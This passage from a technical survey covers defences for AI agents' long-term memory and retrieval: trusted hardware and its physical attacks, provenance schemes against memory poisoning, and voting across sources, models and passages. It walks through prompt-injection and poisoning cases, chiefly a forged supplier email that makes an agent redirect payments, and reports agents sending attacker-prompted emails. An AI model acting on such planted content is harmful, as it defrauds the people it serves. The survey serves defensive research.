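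| Retrieval | The search runs inside the TEE and reads decoys along with the real data. | Two to three times the memory traffic, and half the throughput with one decoy per search |
| Governance | The measurement covers the access rules. A chain of hashes protects the log of who read what. | Under a millisecond per request to apply the rules |

The paper's headline overhead of less than 20% can't include the decoys, since even one per search halves the throughput. One decoy also gives little protection, because the provider sees two groups of records and has a 50% chance of guessing which one the agent wanted. If the agent asks about the same supplier next month and the decoy changes, the group that appears both times is probably the real one. The designers describe this protection as best-effort.

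Deletion by destroying a key is more credible here than in an ordinary service, because the provider never has the key in readable form. But for its keys to survive a restart, the TEE has to save them in an encrypted file on the provider's disk. A provider that kept an old copy of that file could restore it along with the deleted record. Deletion therefore depends on the TEE recognising old files, and MemTrust relies on protected permanent storage or a counter that can't go backwards for this.

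### A security proof that assumes the hardware works

Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present SAG, a scheme that encrypts both texts and embeddings before storing them. In its main version, a user's private records form a chain in which each key produces the next:

keyᵢ₊₁ = HKDF(keyᵢ, user's identifier)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. Someone who steals the key to record 500 therefore can't read the 499 records before it, but can read all the later ones.

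To answer a question, the service gets the first key, decrypts the whole chain and searches the decrypted embeddings. The keys and texts are therefore on the provider's machine during every search. The security proof covers only an attacker who sees the stored data, and assumes that a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the keys and everything the service computes. The proof therefore applies to a stolen disk, but the operator must rely on the hardware for protection from the provider.

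The integrity check also has a gap, because when the service reads a record, it compares a stored hash with the hash of the key, not of the text. The published algorithm would apparently accept an altered ciphertext as long as the key was intact. The tags described earlier would reveal the change because they cover the text itself.

In the paper's tests, SAG stopped all ten attacks on confidentiality and all eight poisoning attacks, including PoisonedRAG. The poisoning result shows that the attackers' texts stayed out of the collection, not that SAG recognises false texts.

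Processing ten passages of 512 characters took 6.4 seconds with chained keys and 2.3 seconds in a simpler version with separate keys. Decryption took only about 6 milliseconds of the 6.4 seconds, but decryption time grows with the number of records. At the same rate, the purchasing agent's 1,048,576 records would take more than eight minutes to decrypt before the first search.

### Onyx: hiding disk reads from the machine's owner

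Large services keep their indexes on solid-state drives because protected memory is expensive. An index of 20 million embeddings needs 64 GB of memory, but only about 2 GB if most of it is on a drive. The drive is outside the TEE, so the provider can see which blocks each search reads, but not their contents.

*Onyx* (Rathee, Watson et al., 2026) hides these reads with oblivious RAM, which Compass also uses to make every access look random. Running Compass unchanged inside a TEE was slow because Compass fetches large blocks to reduce network exchanges, and hiding each access multiplies the data the drive has to read.

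Onyx therefore searches in three stages. It keeps a very rough code for each embedding in protected memory and uses these codes to walk through the graph. When it reads a node's links from the drive, it also reads a more precise code, which it uses to discard most of the candidates. It then fetches the full embeddings of only the remaining candidates. Compared with a common disk-based search, this cuts the data read by a factor of two to five but requires 5% to 15% more reads. The number of reads in each stage is the same for every question, so it reveals nothing about the question.

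Onyx also stores oblivious RAM's blocks in a tree whose nodes have eight branches instead of two. A tree with 2²⁰ leaves then has about seven levels instead of 20, so the program reads fewer blocks along each path.

With one virtual processor, 4 GB of memory and one unit of drive space, Onyx handled about 70 searches per second on the 20 million embeddings, and each search took 12 milliseconds. Compass in a TEE needed about 160 milliseconds per search, with at least four processors and eight drive units. Atlas, which was tested on different collections and machines, took between 0.8 and 37 seconds just to prove a search.

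Rathee and colleagues estimate more than 8 million searches per dollar, but this assumes that the machine is always busy. At their prices, the machine costs about $24 a month, so an agent that makes 10,000 searches a month would get about 420 per dollar, compared with roughly 100 for Compass over a network.

These results assume that the program has no security flaws, that a separate mechanism detects old data, and that nobody breaks the TEE itself. Onyx also doesn't protect against physical attacks, forged attestations, or someone who observes how the program accesses memory inside the TEE.

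### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. One of them, Battering RAM, was developed by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to Intel, this lets the attacker read and write memory that SGX protects. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also breaks SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says the device costs less than €50 and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

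WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes encrypted memory traffic. The processor's memory encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. The researchers recorded ciphertexts whose contents they could guess and used them to build a dictionary for translating encrypted memory back into readable values.

Both attacks worked on the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, extends the listening attack to DDR5, which newer servers use. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must control the operating system's kernel. A provider already has that control on its own machines.

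TEE.fail recovers cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including the keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated machines. Someone with an attestation key can sign any measurement. A provider with such a key could therefore run an altered program on an unprotected machine, and the agent's software would complete all six steps without finding anything wrong.

The manufacturers don't think they have to fix this flaw, because they consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that position and confirms that the research covers the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for this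 technology have always excluded physical attacks.

Later designs haven't solved this problem. *Onyx*, from April 2026, cites Battering RAM and TEE.fail among the attacks outside its threat model. *MemTrust*, also from 2026, claims that TEEs protect against physical attacks but doesn't discuss any of the three attacks.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a company that keeps its servers in its own locked room. But an operator that uses hosted memory wants protection from the provider, and the provider or its data centre has physical access to the machine. A technician replacing memory modules could install an interposer without arousing suspicion.

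Renting machines from a large cloud provider helps somewhat, because the memory company's staff then can't physically access them. But the staff could buy a similar server, extract its attestation key and use the key to vouch for an unprotected machine. To prevent this, the operator would need the cloud provider to confirm that it owns the processor named in the attestation.

TEEs have also had flaws that attackers could exploit through software. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which broke SEV-SNP's integrity protection in 2023. It also lists a flaw Google found in 2025 that let malicious microcode (the processor's internal program) run on AMD chips. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so the agent's software must check the firmware version.

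### When hardware is the reasonable choice

Attested hardware makes sense when the provider has to work on readable text, as in managed memory, or when an agent searches a large collection too often to wait for proofs. It keeps administrators from browsing records and the provider from mining them for other purposes, and it limits what an intruder in the operating system can learn. It also lets the operator check that the provider runs the agreed search or extraction model instead of a cheaper one, if the measurement covers the model.

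Attested hardware is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a careless or curious provider, but a much weaker one against a provider, employee or government willing to tamper with the machine. The equipment needed for tampering costs at most about $1,000, and a single false payment could be worth €50,000. The purchasing company could accept this risk for notes about delivery times, but perhaps not for the price limits in a large negotiation.

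The company could rely on hardware for only some of the work. A managed service in a TEE could extract and search the records, while the company checks each account number against the original message, using a root hash it keeps itself. Someone who broke the TEE could then read the company's notes, but couldn't redirect a payment just by changing an account number.

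## Tracing where a record came from and what it may authorize

Suppose a forged email says that the bearing supplier now has an account ending in 8820, and the agent saves this in a note. When the supplier's next invoice arrives, the service returns the note as a remembered fact. Neither a hash nor a search proof would reveal the fraud, but the note's provenance, the recorded history of where it came from, might.

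A signature shows that the agent wrote the note. A record of the channel shows that the information arrived through a mailbox that anyone can write to, and a derivation history shows that the agent was reading the email when it wrote the note. None of this shows whether the supplier has really changed banks, because a genuine notice from the supplier could have the same provenance.

Provenance still helps determine a record's authority, meaning what an agent may do based on it. An email from outside the organization can justify telling an employee that a payment account may have changed, but not sending €50,000 to the new account.

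### How a summary loses its origin

If the agent saved the email word for word, the label "email from outside" could stay attached to it. But the agent usually writes its own note instead, such as "Bearing supplier: account ends in 8820 since March". Its software may then file the note as the agent's own work and sign it with the agent's key. The signature is genuine, but the record no longer shows that the information came from the email.

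*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and describes two other forms. A trusted tool may repeat hostile text, as when the company's own invoice reader returns the account number from a fraudster's PDF. An attacker may also plant the same claim in several places so the copies look like independent confirmation.

*MemLineage* tests whether summarising an outside document can launder its content into trusted memory. In one session, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary under the user's name. In the next session, it read only the summary. When signatures were the only protection, the summary counted as trusted, and the agent sent an email that the document had prompted. That run was scripted. With live models and no protection, OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and gpt-5.4-mini in 2 of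 10, while gpt-5.2 never tried. When the memory kept the link to the document, no email went out.

### MemLineage: following the derivation history

MemLineage's software signs each new record together with a list of its parents, the stored records that were in the model's input when it wrote the new one. It also estimates how much each parent influenced the new record, as a weight between 0 and 1. Each record has a level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new record takes the worst level among its influential parents:

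level(c) = the highest level(p) among all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new record, w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If the email is stored at level 3 with a weight of 0.9, and the threshold is 0.3, the agent's note is also at level 3, even though the agent signed it.

Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the software checks which records the account number came from. If those records are at level 2 or 3, it can refuse the payment, ask a person, or remove them and let the model try again. It can also replace the number with one from a source that the operator's rules accept for bank details, such as a bill from the bank's own system.

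The paper proves that distrust persists along a chain of records if every link's weight exceeds the threshold, because each such link passes the distrust on. But this condition may not hold. Suppose the agent keeps summarising its own summaries, the first link has a weight of 0.9, and each later weight is 0.7 times the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3. The last summary therefore has no influential parent, so MemLineage labels it trusted by default. Raising the threshold makes this failure more likely.

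An attacker can also try to include text that leads the model estimating the weights to give the hostile document a low weight. The operator can prevent this by giving every parent a weight of 1, but then even an untrusted document that had no real influence makes the new record untrusted. Software that fails to list a parent is harder to deal with. The operator can refuse every sensitive action based on a record without parents, but this also blocks reminders that a user entered directly.

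In scripted tests, three kinds of attack always succeeded without protection. Signatures alone stopped one of them, and MemLineage stopped all three. This confirms that the software follows its rule, but gives little evidence of how often real models would be deceived. In a small test with a live model, six banking tasks contained an attack, and the agent was told to trust whatever its tools returned. All six attacks succeeded without protection, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six original tasks without protection, two when MemLineage refused the false payments, and four when MemLineage replaced the attacker's values with trusted ones.

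MemLineage lets the agent keep reading untrusted records, so its main drawback is that it blocks some legitimate actions. In a scripted comparison of 13 legitimate actions that involved both trusted and untrusted information, a rule against any action with untrusted text in the input blocked all 13. MemLineage, which checks individual values, allowed nine.

### Binding authority to the origin

Louck objects that an attacker can influence the estimated links MemLineage relies on. Louck's scheme, TMA-NM, therefore uses no weights. It sets a record's authority when the record is written, based on the channel it came through. What users type or approved tools return may cause an action, and the agent's own notes may inform an answer. Text from outside has no authority, and neither does anything derived from it, however small the outside text's influence. If a tool receives untrusted input, its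 output is also untrusted. Under these rules, the agent's note and the invoice reader's output would both be untrusted.

Before a payment, the software takes the account number and applies these rules in order:

1. If no untrusted record suggested the number, it allows the payment.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number, it allows the payment.
3. If the user has authorised exactly this payment, it allows the payment and cancels the authorisation so that nobody can reuse it.
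4. Otherwise, it refuses and asks the user to confirm.

Two sources count as independent only if they have different identities, belong to different organisations or administrative domains, and don't draw on the same data. The company's supplier database and the bank's confirmation service might qualify, unless someone updated the database from the fraudster's email.

Louck tested the rules with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps. It found a successful attack against any check that relies on a record's text or on derivation links that an attacker can break, and against the scheme without labels set when records are written. The complete scheme was safe in all 3,270 states the model could reach, but the model had only three records and two sessions. The checker also confirmed that no single step can break the safety condition, and Louck argues by hand that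 this extends to any number of records. The result assumes that every channel has the correct label.

Without protection, direct forgeries succeeded 84% of the time across eight language models, and laundered ones 68%. Neither succeeded with TMA-NM, while Louck's version of a MemLineage-style lineage check let through 47% of the laundered attacks. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation and asked the user about the rest. When the attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, but requiring three sources stopped it.

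The scheme protects only the agent's actions, so a false record can still affect its answers. If a seller plants a false preference for a brand of bearings, the agent may still recommend that brand to an employee. Louck explicitly leaves this problem out.

### SAFE-Mem: limiting what a source can establish

In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) address answers as well, by asking what each source is entitled to establish. They divide claims into five kinds, ordered by how much each would determine the agent's behavior.

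| Kind, from weakest to strongest | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Description | An email states that the supplier has changed banks. |
| Attribute | The supplier's account ends in 8820. |
| Preference | The company prefers this supplier's bearings. |
| Rule | The agent checks every invoice against the delivery note. |
| Permission | This supplier's invoices need no second approval. |

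When information arrives, SAFE-Mem records the channel of every sentence. A user's own words can establish any of the five kinds. Another person in a conversation can establish attributes, but only about themselves. An email, web page or document can establish only a description of what it contains. A claim's usable level is then

level = min(kind, authority)

where the authority is the strongest kind that its source can establish. If the email claims that no second approval is necessary, the kind is a permission, but the authority is only a description, so the level is a description too. If several sources were in view when the model extracted the claim, the weakest one determines the authority.

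When a request comes in, a model given only the request classifies the kind of claim needed to answer it. The software then excludes all records below that level before the search ranks the rest. The agent may use the note to answer "What did the email say about the supplier's bank?", which needs a description, but not "Which account does the supplier use?", which needs an attribute. If the model misclassifies the second question and the note is included, another check refuses the payment because the account number appears only in a description.

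That extra check seems worthwhile. Judged against Li and colleagues' own classifications, GPT-5.6-terra correctly separated requests for descriptions from all others 94% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 85% of the time. Excluding a description also worked better than labelling it as one and letting the model decide how to use it. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time with exclusion and 19.6% with labelling.

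SAFE-Mem guarantees that a claim from outside documents can never serve a request for anything stronger than a description, regardless of what the documents contain or how many copies exist. This holds as long as the channel records are correct and no user has endorsed the claim. But if an employee tells the agent to "remember the new account in this email", SAFE-Mem raises the forged account number to an attribute, and it passes both checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user can be persuaded to endorse a claim, and that the design does not cover false facts that don't rely on borrowed authority.

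SAFE-Mem also records whom a source may speak for, which matters when several users share a memory. In a test on patient records, one user carried out the MINJA attack described earlier. The agent then drafted a query about the wrong patient for 72.4% of the victims' questions, but the final check stopped all of these queries. Without the limit on whom a source may speak for, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded.

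### PerMIT: sending every outside value through one gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps outside text away from the agent's main model unless someone approves it. It stores everything from emails, web pages and tools as untrusted and doesn't alter it afterwards. A separate model without access to tools searches this material. The main model receives only a placeholder, such as "value 17", so instructions hidden in an email can't reach it.

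If the main model tries to use value 17 in a payment, the software pauses and displays the exact account number, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another model then approves or rejects the number. Account numbers that the user typed don't need approval.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. According to Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one that the user typed or one that somebody approved for that exact tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices, but with different untrusted text in memory:

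DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)

DT is everything the software displayed for approval, including the decisions, and Beh is everything the main model did. If two runs had identical displays, the agent behaved identically in both. The fraudster's email can therefore influence the agent only through something the software displayed.

The researchers checked the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, though so far they share the files only on request. The theorems assume that the labels are correct, that stored text doesn't change and that the display is faithful, but not that approved values are true. An employee who sees "8820, from an email by the supplier" could easily approve it even if the number is wrong.

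Approvals also perhaps last too long. They cover a value and a tool, but not the purpose, time or other details of the action. If an employee approves account 8820 for a small stationery order, the agent may later use the same account to pay the bearing supplier without asking. Louck's single-use authorisations, which also cover the amount, would be safer for payments.

Trojan Hippo is a set of attacks in which a planted email later causes the agent to leak private data. Up to 80% of these attacks succeeded against four unprotected models, depending on the memory system. With PerMIT, none succeeded when a model made the decisions at the gate, and at most 10% succeeded even when the gate approved everything. However, each configuration was tested with only about 20 attacks, so a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

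The model at the gate also rejected 8% to 32% of the harmless values it saw in the main tests. In the worst combination, a score for useful memory abilities was 50, compared with 90 when every decision was correct. A person might make better decisions, but would have to make many of them.

PerMIT can reduce this work by letting users share approvals. Once an entry has enough approvals (ten in the experiments), others can use it without asking. If someone rejects the entry, the next 31 eligible users who request it form a panel, and 20 approvals clear it. Jiang and colleagues calculate the risk from an attacker with two identities, one of them on the panel, assuming each honest reviewer spots a false entry 60% of the time. The chance that eight honest reviewers all miss it is 0.4⁸, or 0.07%. The chance that at least 19 of the panel's 30 honest members wrongly approve it is 0.83%. The attacker's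 total chance of success is therefore at most 0.9% per attempt.

But the attacker can try more than once, and the risk is higher when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In a live test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries gained general approval.

### Whether strict rules prevent legitimate learning

An agent that distrusts everything from outside might fail to learn from contracts, manuals and emails. Li and colleagues raise this objection against TMA-NM and support it with their own measurements on Dash and colleagues' MPBench. In the table, recall is the share of users' explicit requests to remember something for which the agent later answered correctly from memory.

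| Protection | Attack success, GPT-5.6-terra | Recall, GPT-5.6-terra | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 72.3% | 45.4% | 81.1% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 6.2% | 85.9% |

TMA-NM's recall is low because users often ask an agent to remember something while giving it a document. TMA-NM then treats the whole memory as derived from the document, whereas SAFE-Mem separates the user's sentences from the rest.

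The comparison isn't entirely fair to Louck, whose scheme is meant to restrict actions. For the table, Li and colleagues withheld every record derived from outside text, even when the agent only had to answer a question. When they restricted only security-relevant values, which is closer to Louck's aim, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 39.4% of the time. MemLineage similarly does poorly because it controls actions and the test scored answers. The table is therefore not a good reason for an operator who worries only about false payments to reject either design.

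Louck anticipates the objection and answers that the scheme doesn't forbid unconfirmed actions, but prompts the user once. In an experiment where independent sources couldn't be used for confirmation, the agent completed 77% of tasks, down from 96%. Louck hasn't measured how often two independent sources are available in practice. There may be none for a small supplier's bank account, so the company would have to confirm each change itself. That seems acceptable, because suppliers rarely change banks.

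SAFE-Mem loses some useful information too. On long conversations, it was about four points less accurate than the same memory without the exclusion rule. In another test, it scored 58% overall, compared with 45% for an ordinary memory, but did worse on questions about the user's preferences and on those that combined several sessions.

Learning procedures from documents is a harder case. A software manual is supposed to guide the agent through installing a package, but under SAFE-Mem it can only establish a description, so the agent could report the steps but would need the user's endorsement before treating them as a rule. After the Context7 flaw, that restriction looks reasonable for commands that read secrets or delete files, though getting endorsement for every harmless setting would be tedious.

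Jiang and colleagues offer their approval gate as an answer to this kind of objection, and have some evidence that learning through it works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 on customer-support tasks without shared knowledge and 0.80 with knowledge that 90 agents had collected and approved. For GLM-5, which already scored 0.96, the difference was too small to be meaningful.

### When another company holds the labels or the keys

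All four designs assume that someone honest keeps the labels. That assumption is plausible if the operator runs the protective software, but not if a provider supplies both the memory and the protection.

| Design | What it relies on | What a dishonest provider could do if it controlled this |
|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Signing keys, the root of the log and a complete list of parents | Sign a forged note as trusted, or leave the email off the list |
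| TMA-NM | Correct channel labels and the software's own record of them | Label the fraudster's email as the output of a trusted tool |
| SAFE-Mem | Channel records and a search that excludes weak claims | Raise the email's authority, or skip the exclusion |
| PerMIT | Correct labels, unchanged text and a faithful display | Show one account number for approval and release another |

Louck's test with the Mem0 memory system suggests how to separate storing a record from deciding what it may authorize. Mem0 rewrote the stored text, while Louck's software kept each record's authority in its own log. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without protection and in none with it. The test didn't simulate a dishonest provider, but this separation should also prevent a provider from raising a record's authority.

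An operator can achieve much of this by signing each record before uploading it:

signature = Sign(k, text ‖ channel ‖ authority ‖ hashes of the parents)

If only the operator has the key k, the provider can't change the text, relabel the email as a user's statement or remove it from the list of parents. Signing preserves whatever the operator's software recorded, including its mistakes. The operator could also keep the labels on its own machine, where they would take up only about 1 MB at one byte per record.

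Managed memory breaks these signatures because the provider's model rewrites the text. The safest default is to treat the rewritten text as coming from outside. If the agent's software checks a record against the original messages, as described earlier for account numbers, it can give the record the lowest authority among those messages. If the provider named only a genuine message as the source instead of the forged email, the record would fail this check, because that message wouldn't contain the number 8820.

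Rules that apply during a search are harder to enforce from outside. The agent's software can check the signed labels on returned records and discard records that are too weak, but this may leave it with few results or none. For payments, the company could keep employee-confirmed bank details in a separate collection and have the agent search only that collection.

### Signed documents from outside

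Signatures can also establish the origin of documents that the operator didn't write. Many mail servers use DKIM, which signs outgoing messages with a key belonging to the sender's domain. Companies can sign PDF files. Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed history to a file, which can include its issuer, the software that made it and any edits. Publishers and camera makers use them mainly for pictures and video.

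Ordinary web pages usually have no signature on their text, so a missing signature is not a sign of fraud. The encrypted connection shows the agent which site delivered the page, but the saved text doesn't prove this to anyone else. The purchasing company can find out how useful a signature rule would be by counting how many of last year's invoices and bank notices had a valid signature. If only a few did, the rule would send almost every notice to an employee.

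Preparing documents for search can also destroy evidence of where they came from. A signature normally covers a whole file, so it no longer matches once software extracts the text and splits it into chunks. The operator has to verify the signature when the file arrives, keep the original, and record which file each chunk came from.

A false notice with a valid signature passes all of these checks. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like the supplier's and correctly sign emails from it. The agent's software should compare the signer with the domain or key in the original contract, not with the name in the message. But if the fraudster has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, a notice with a false account number will carry a signature from the right domain. A signing key that the supplier keeps outside its email system would make this fraud harder, unless the fraudster persuades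 someone at the supplier to sign the notice.

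## Comparing several sources or copies

Comparing independent sources guards against false content. For example, if a false notice comes from the supplier's own hijacked mailbox, only another source can contradict it, so the purchasing agent could look up the account in the supplier directory. The agent could also ask several providers for copies of the same record, which guards instead against a provider that gives false answers, loses records or goes down.

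### How many copies the operator needs

Suppose the company stores the same records with several providers, and up to f of them may lie. The number of providers it needs depends on whether the agent can recognise a genuine record by itself.

If the records are unsigned, the agent can only accept what most providers return. In the worst case, all f dishonest providers return the same false record, so the agent needs f + 1 honest answers to outvote them. This requires 2f + 1 providers in total, which is three when f is one and five when f is two.

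If the operator signs each record together with a version number, a dishonest provider can withhold a record or return an old one, but it can't invent one. The agent discards answers with invalid signatures and uses the highest version it receives, so one honest, up-to-date copy is enough. If at most f providers are dishonest, at least one of any f + 1 is honest, but that one must have received the latest update, and the agent has to wait for its answer. An agent that keeps the current Merkle root can stop at the first answer that matches it, so additional copies only help when a provider fails or refuses to answer.

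Providers need more members when they must agree on the order of updates among themselves. Suppose two agents change the same account at about the same time, over an asynchronous network, meaning one with no limit on how long a message can take. Of n providers, f may never answer, so the others have to decide after n − f answers. But the silent ones may be honest and merely slow, while f of those that answered are lying. The honest answers must still outnumber the lies:

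(n − f) − f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

Tolerating one lying provider requires four providers, three of which must confirm each update. Any two groups of three share at least two providers, and at most one of these lies. At least one honest provider therefore takes part in both decisions and will refuse to confirm conflicting updates. Signatures don't reduce the number of providers needed, because a lying provider can sign one order of updates for one agent and a different order for another.

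The purchasing company doesn't need four providers, because its own small database of root hashes already determines the order of its updates. Four are useful when several companies share a memory and none trusts another to run it.

The formulas count failed copies, and storing copies with different companies does not ensure that they fail separately. If three memory companies rent machines from the same cloud provider, an intruder there may control all three copies. Each additional copy is also another place the negotiated prices can leak from, unless the operator encrypts the records first.

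Comparing search results is harder than comparing single records. Approximate searches at two honest providers can return different lists, so a majority vote makes sense only if all providers run the same search on the same index. If records are signed, the agent can instead combine all the lists, since no provider can add a forged record. If three searches each independently miss the payment hold 10% of the time, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But providers that use the same index and software will probably miss the same records.

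Comparing copies does not reveal a falsehood that was already in the original. If the agent's note lists the forged account ending in 8820 and five honest providers each store a copy, all five will return that number.

### What a shared error does to a majority

To catch the forged account, the agent needs sources that got their information in different ways. Suppose it compares three business directories, each of which gives a wrong account 5% of the time, and assume the worst case, in which wrong directories all give the same number. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

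3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a common-cause error, an error the directories share because they drew on the same origin. For example, all three may have copied the number from the supplier's website after a fraudster changed it. All three are then wrong together 2% of the time. In the remaining 98% of cases, each errs independently at a rate of 3.06%, which keeps its overall rate at 5%. The majority is now wrong with probability

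0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.0306² × 0.9694 + 0.0306³) = 2.3%

Each directory is as accurate as before, but the majority is wrong three times as often. Consulting five directories would reduce the majority's error rate to 0.1% if the errors were independent, but only to 2.0% with the shared error. Adding more directories that copy from the same website cannot bring it below 2%.

How often directories and web pages share errors depends on which ones copy from which, and few of them disclose this. The company can estimate the rate by looking up accounts it has already confirmed by phone. Two directories with independent 5% error rates would both be wrong about 2 or 3 times in 1,000. With the shared error above, both would be wrong about 21 times in 1,000.

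### How often language models share errors

An operator might also have several language models read the same record and accept the majority's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which offers more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

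Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

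These figures don't measure how often a majority is wrong, because they leave out the questions that at least one of the two models got right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) directly tested majority voting among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often missed the right answer because models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on over 99% of questions.

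*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. All this evidence comes from exam questions and résumé ratings, which are harder than copying an account number out of an email. But if a fraudster wrote the email to mislead its reader, wording that deceives one model may well deceive others.

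### RobustRAG: reading each passage separately

The agent can also take a vote among the passages it retrieves. In ordinary RAG, the model reads them all at once, so a single planted passage can change how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately before combining the answers, so a planted passage can spoil only the answer drawn from it.

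For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts votes. Free text is harder to count because two correct answers may use different words. One version therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in at least μ answers, where

μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

and n is the number of passages that led to an answer other than "I don't know". With ten answers, μ is 2, so a word that only one planted passage supports drops out. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. A second version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage.

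This design allows a mathematical guarantee. Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system provably answers correctly regardless of what an attacker writes in one of ten passages. With the language model Mistral-7B, certified accuracy on questions about the news was 71% for multiple-choice answers and 38% for short free-text answers.

In a test with real attacks on the short-answer questions, a planted instruction cut the accuracy of ordinary RAG to 5%, while RobustRAG scored 72%. RobustRAG's certified accuracy is much lower, at 38%, because the guarantee covers any passage an attacker could write, while the test covered only known attacks. The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are written by an attacker.

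RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. With GPT-3.5, it also lowered accuracy on short answers from 65% to 56% when there was no attack.

### How large a lead is safe

An operator can work out how much manipulation a vote withstands. Suppose the leading answer would get a votes and its closest rival b if every passage were honest. An attacker who controls m of the votes does the most damage by taking them all from the leader and giving them to the rival. The lead is then

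(a − m) − (b + m) = (a − b) − 2m

so the leader still wins if a − b is greater than 2m. The same reasoning works in reverse for the vote that the operator actually sees. If the lead is greater than 2m, the same answer would have won with m honest votes in place of the attacker's.

Suppose the agent retrieves ten records about the bearing supplier. Seven give the account ending in 4471, two give 8820, and one contains no account number. If the attacker controls at most two votes, the result is safe, because switching both to 8820 would reduce the lead of 5 by only 4, and 4471 would still win by 5 to 4. If the attacker may control three, the result isn't safe, because the honest vote could have been 5 to 4 for 8820.

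Xiang and colleagues use a smaller margin when the attacker can only add passages. An operator who could count only the honest votes would need a lead of just over m, since the attacker can't take votes away from the leader. But an operator looking at ten results doesn't know which are honest, and a planted record may have pushed an honest one off the list. The larger margin covers this case. It also covers an attacker who alters existing passages, which Xiang and colleagues treat as removing a passage and then adding one. Against one altered passage, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 59% instead of 71%.

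### ReliabilityRAG: keeping the records that agree

RobustRAG's keywords lose much of the content of longer answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
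3. The system finds the largest set of documents without a contradiction. If there is a tie, it prefers the set with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model reads the documents in that set together and writes the final answer.

Suppose the records ranked first and third give 4471, and those ranked second and fourth give 8820. The two sets tie with two records each, so the system keeps the first and third.

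Shen and colleagues tested this with ten documents per question, one of which contained a hostile instruction. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the news questions and its scores out of 100 for the biographies.

| Test | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, no attack | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| News questions, hostile document ranked first | 49% | 68% | 70% |
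| News questions, hostile document ranked last | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, no attack | 81 | 61 | 80 |
| Biographies, hostile document ranked last | 10 | 61 | 79 |

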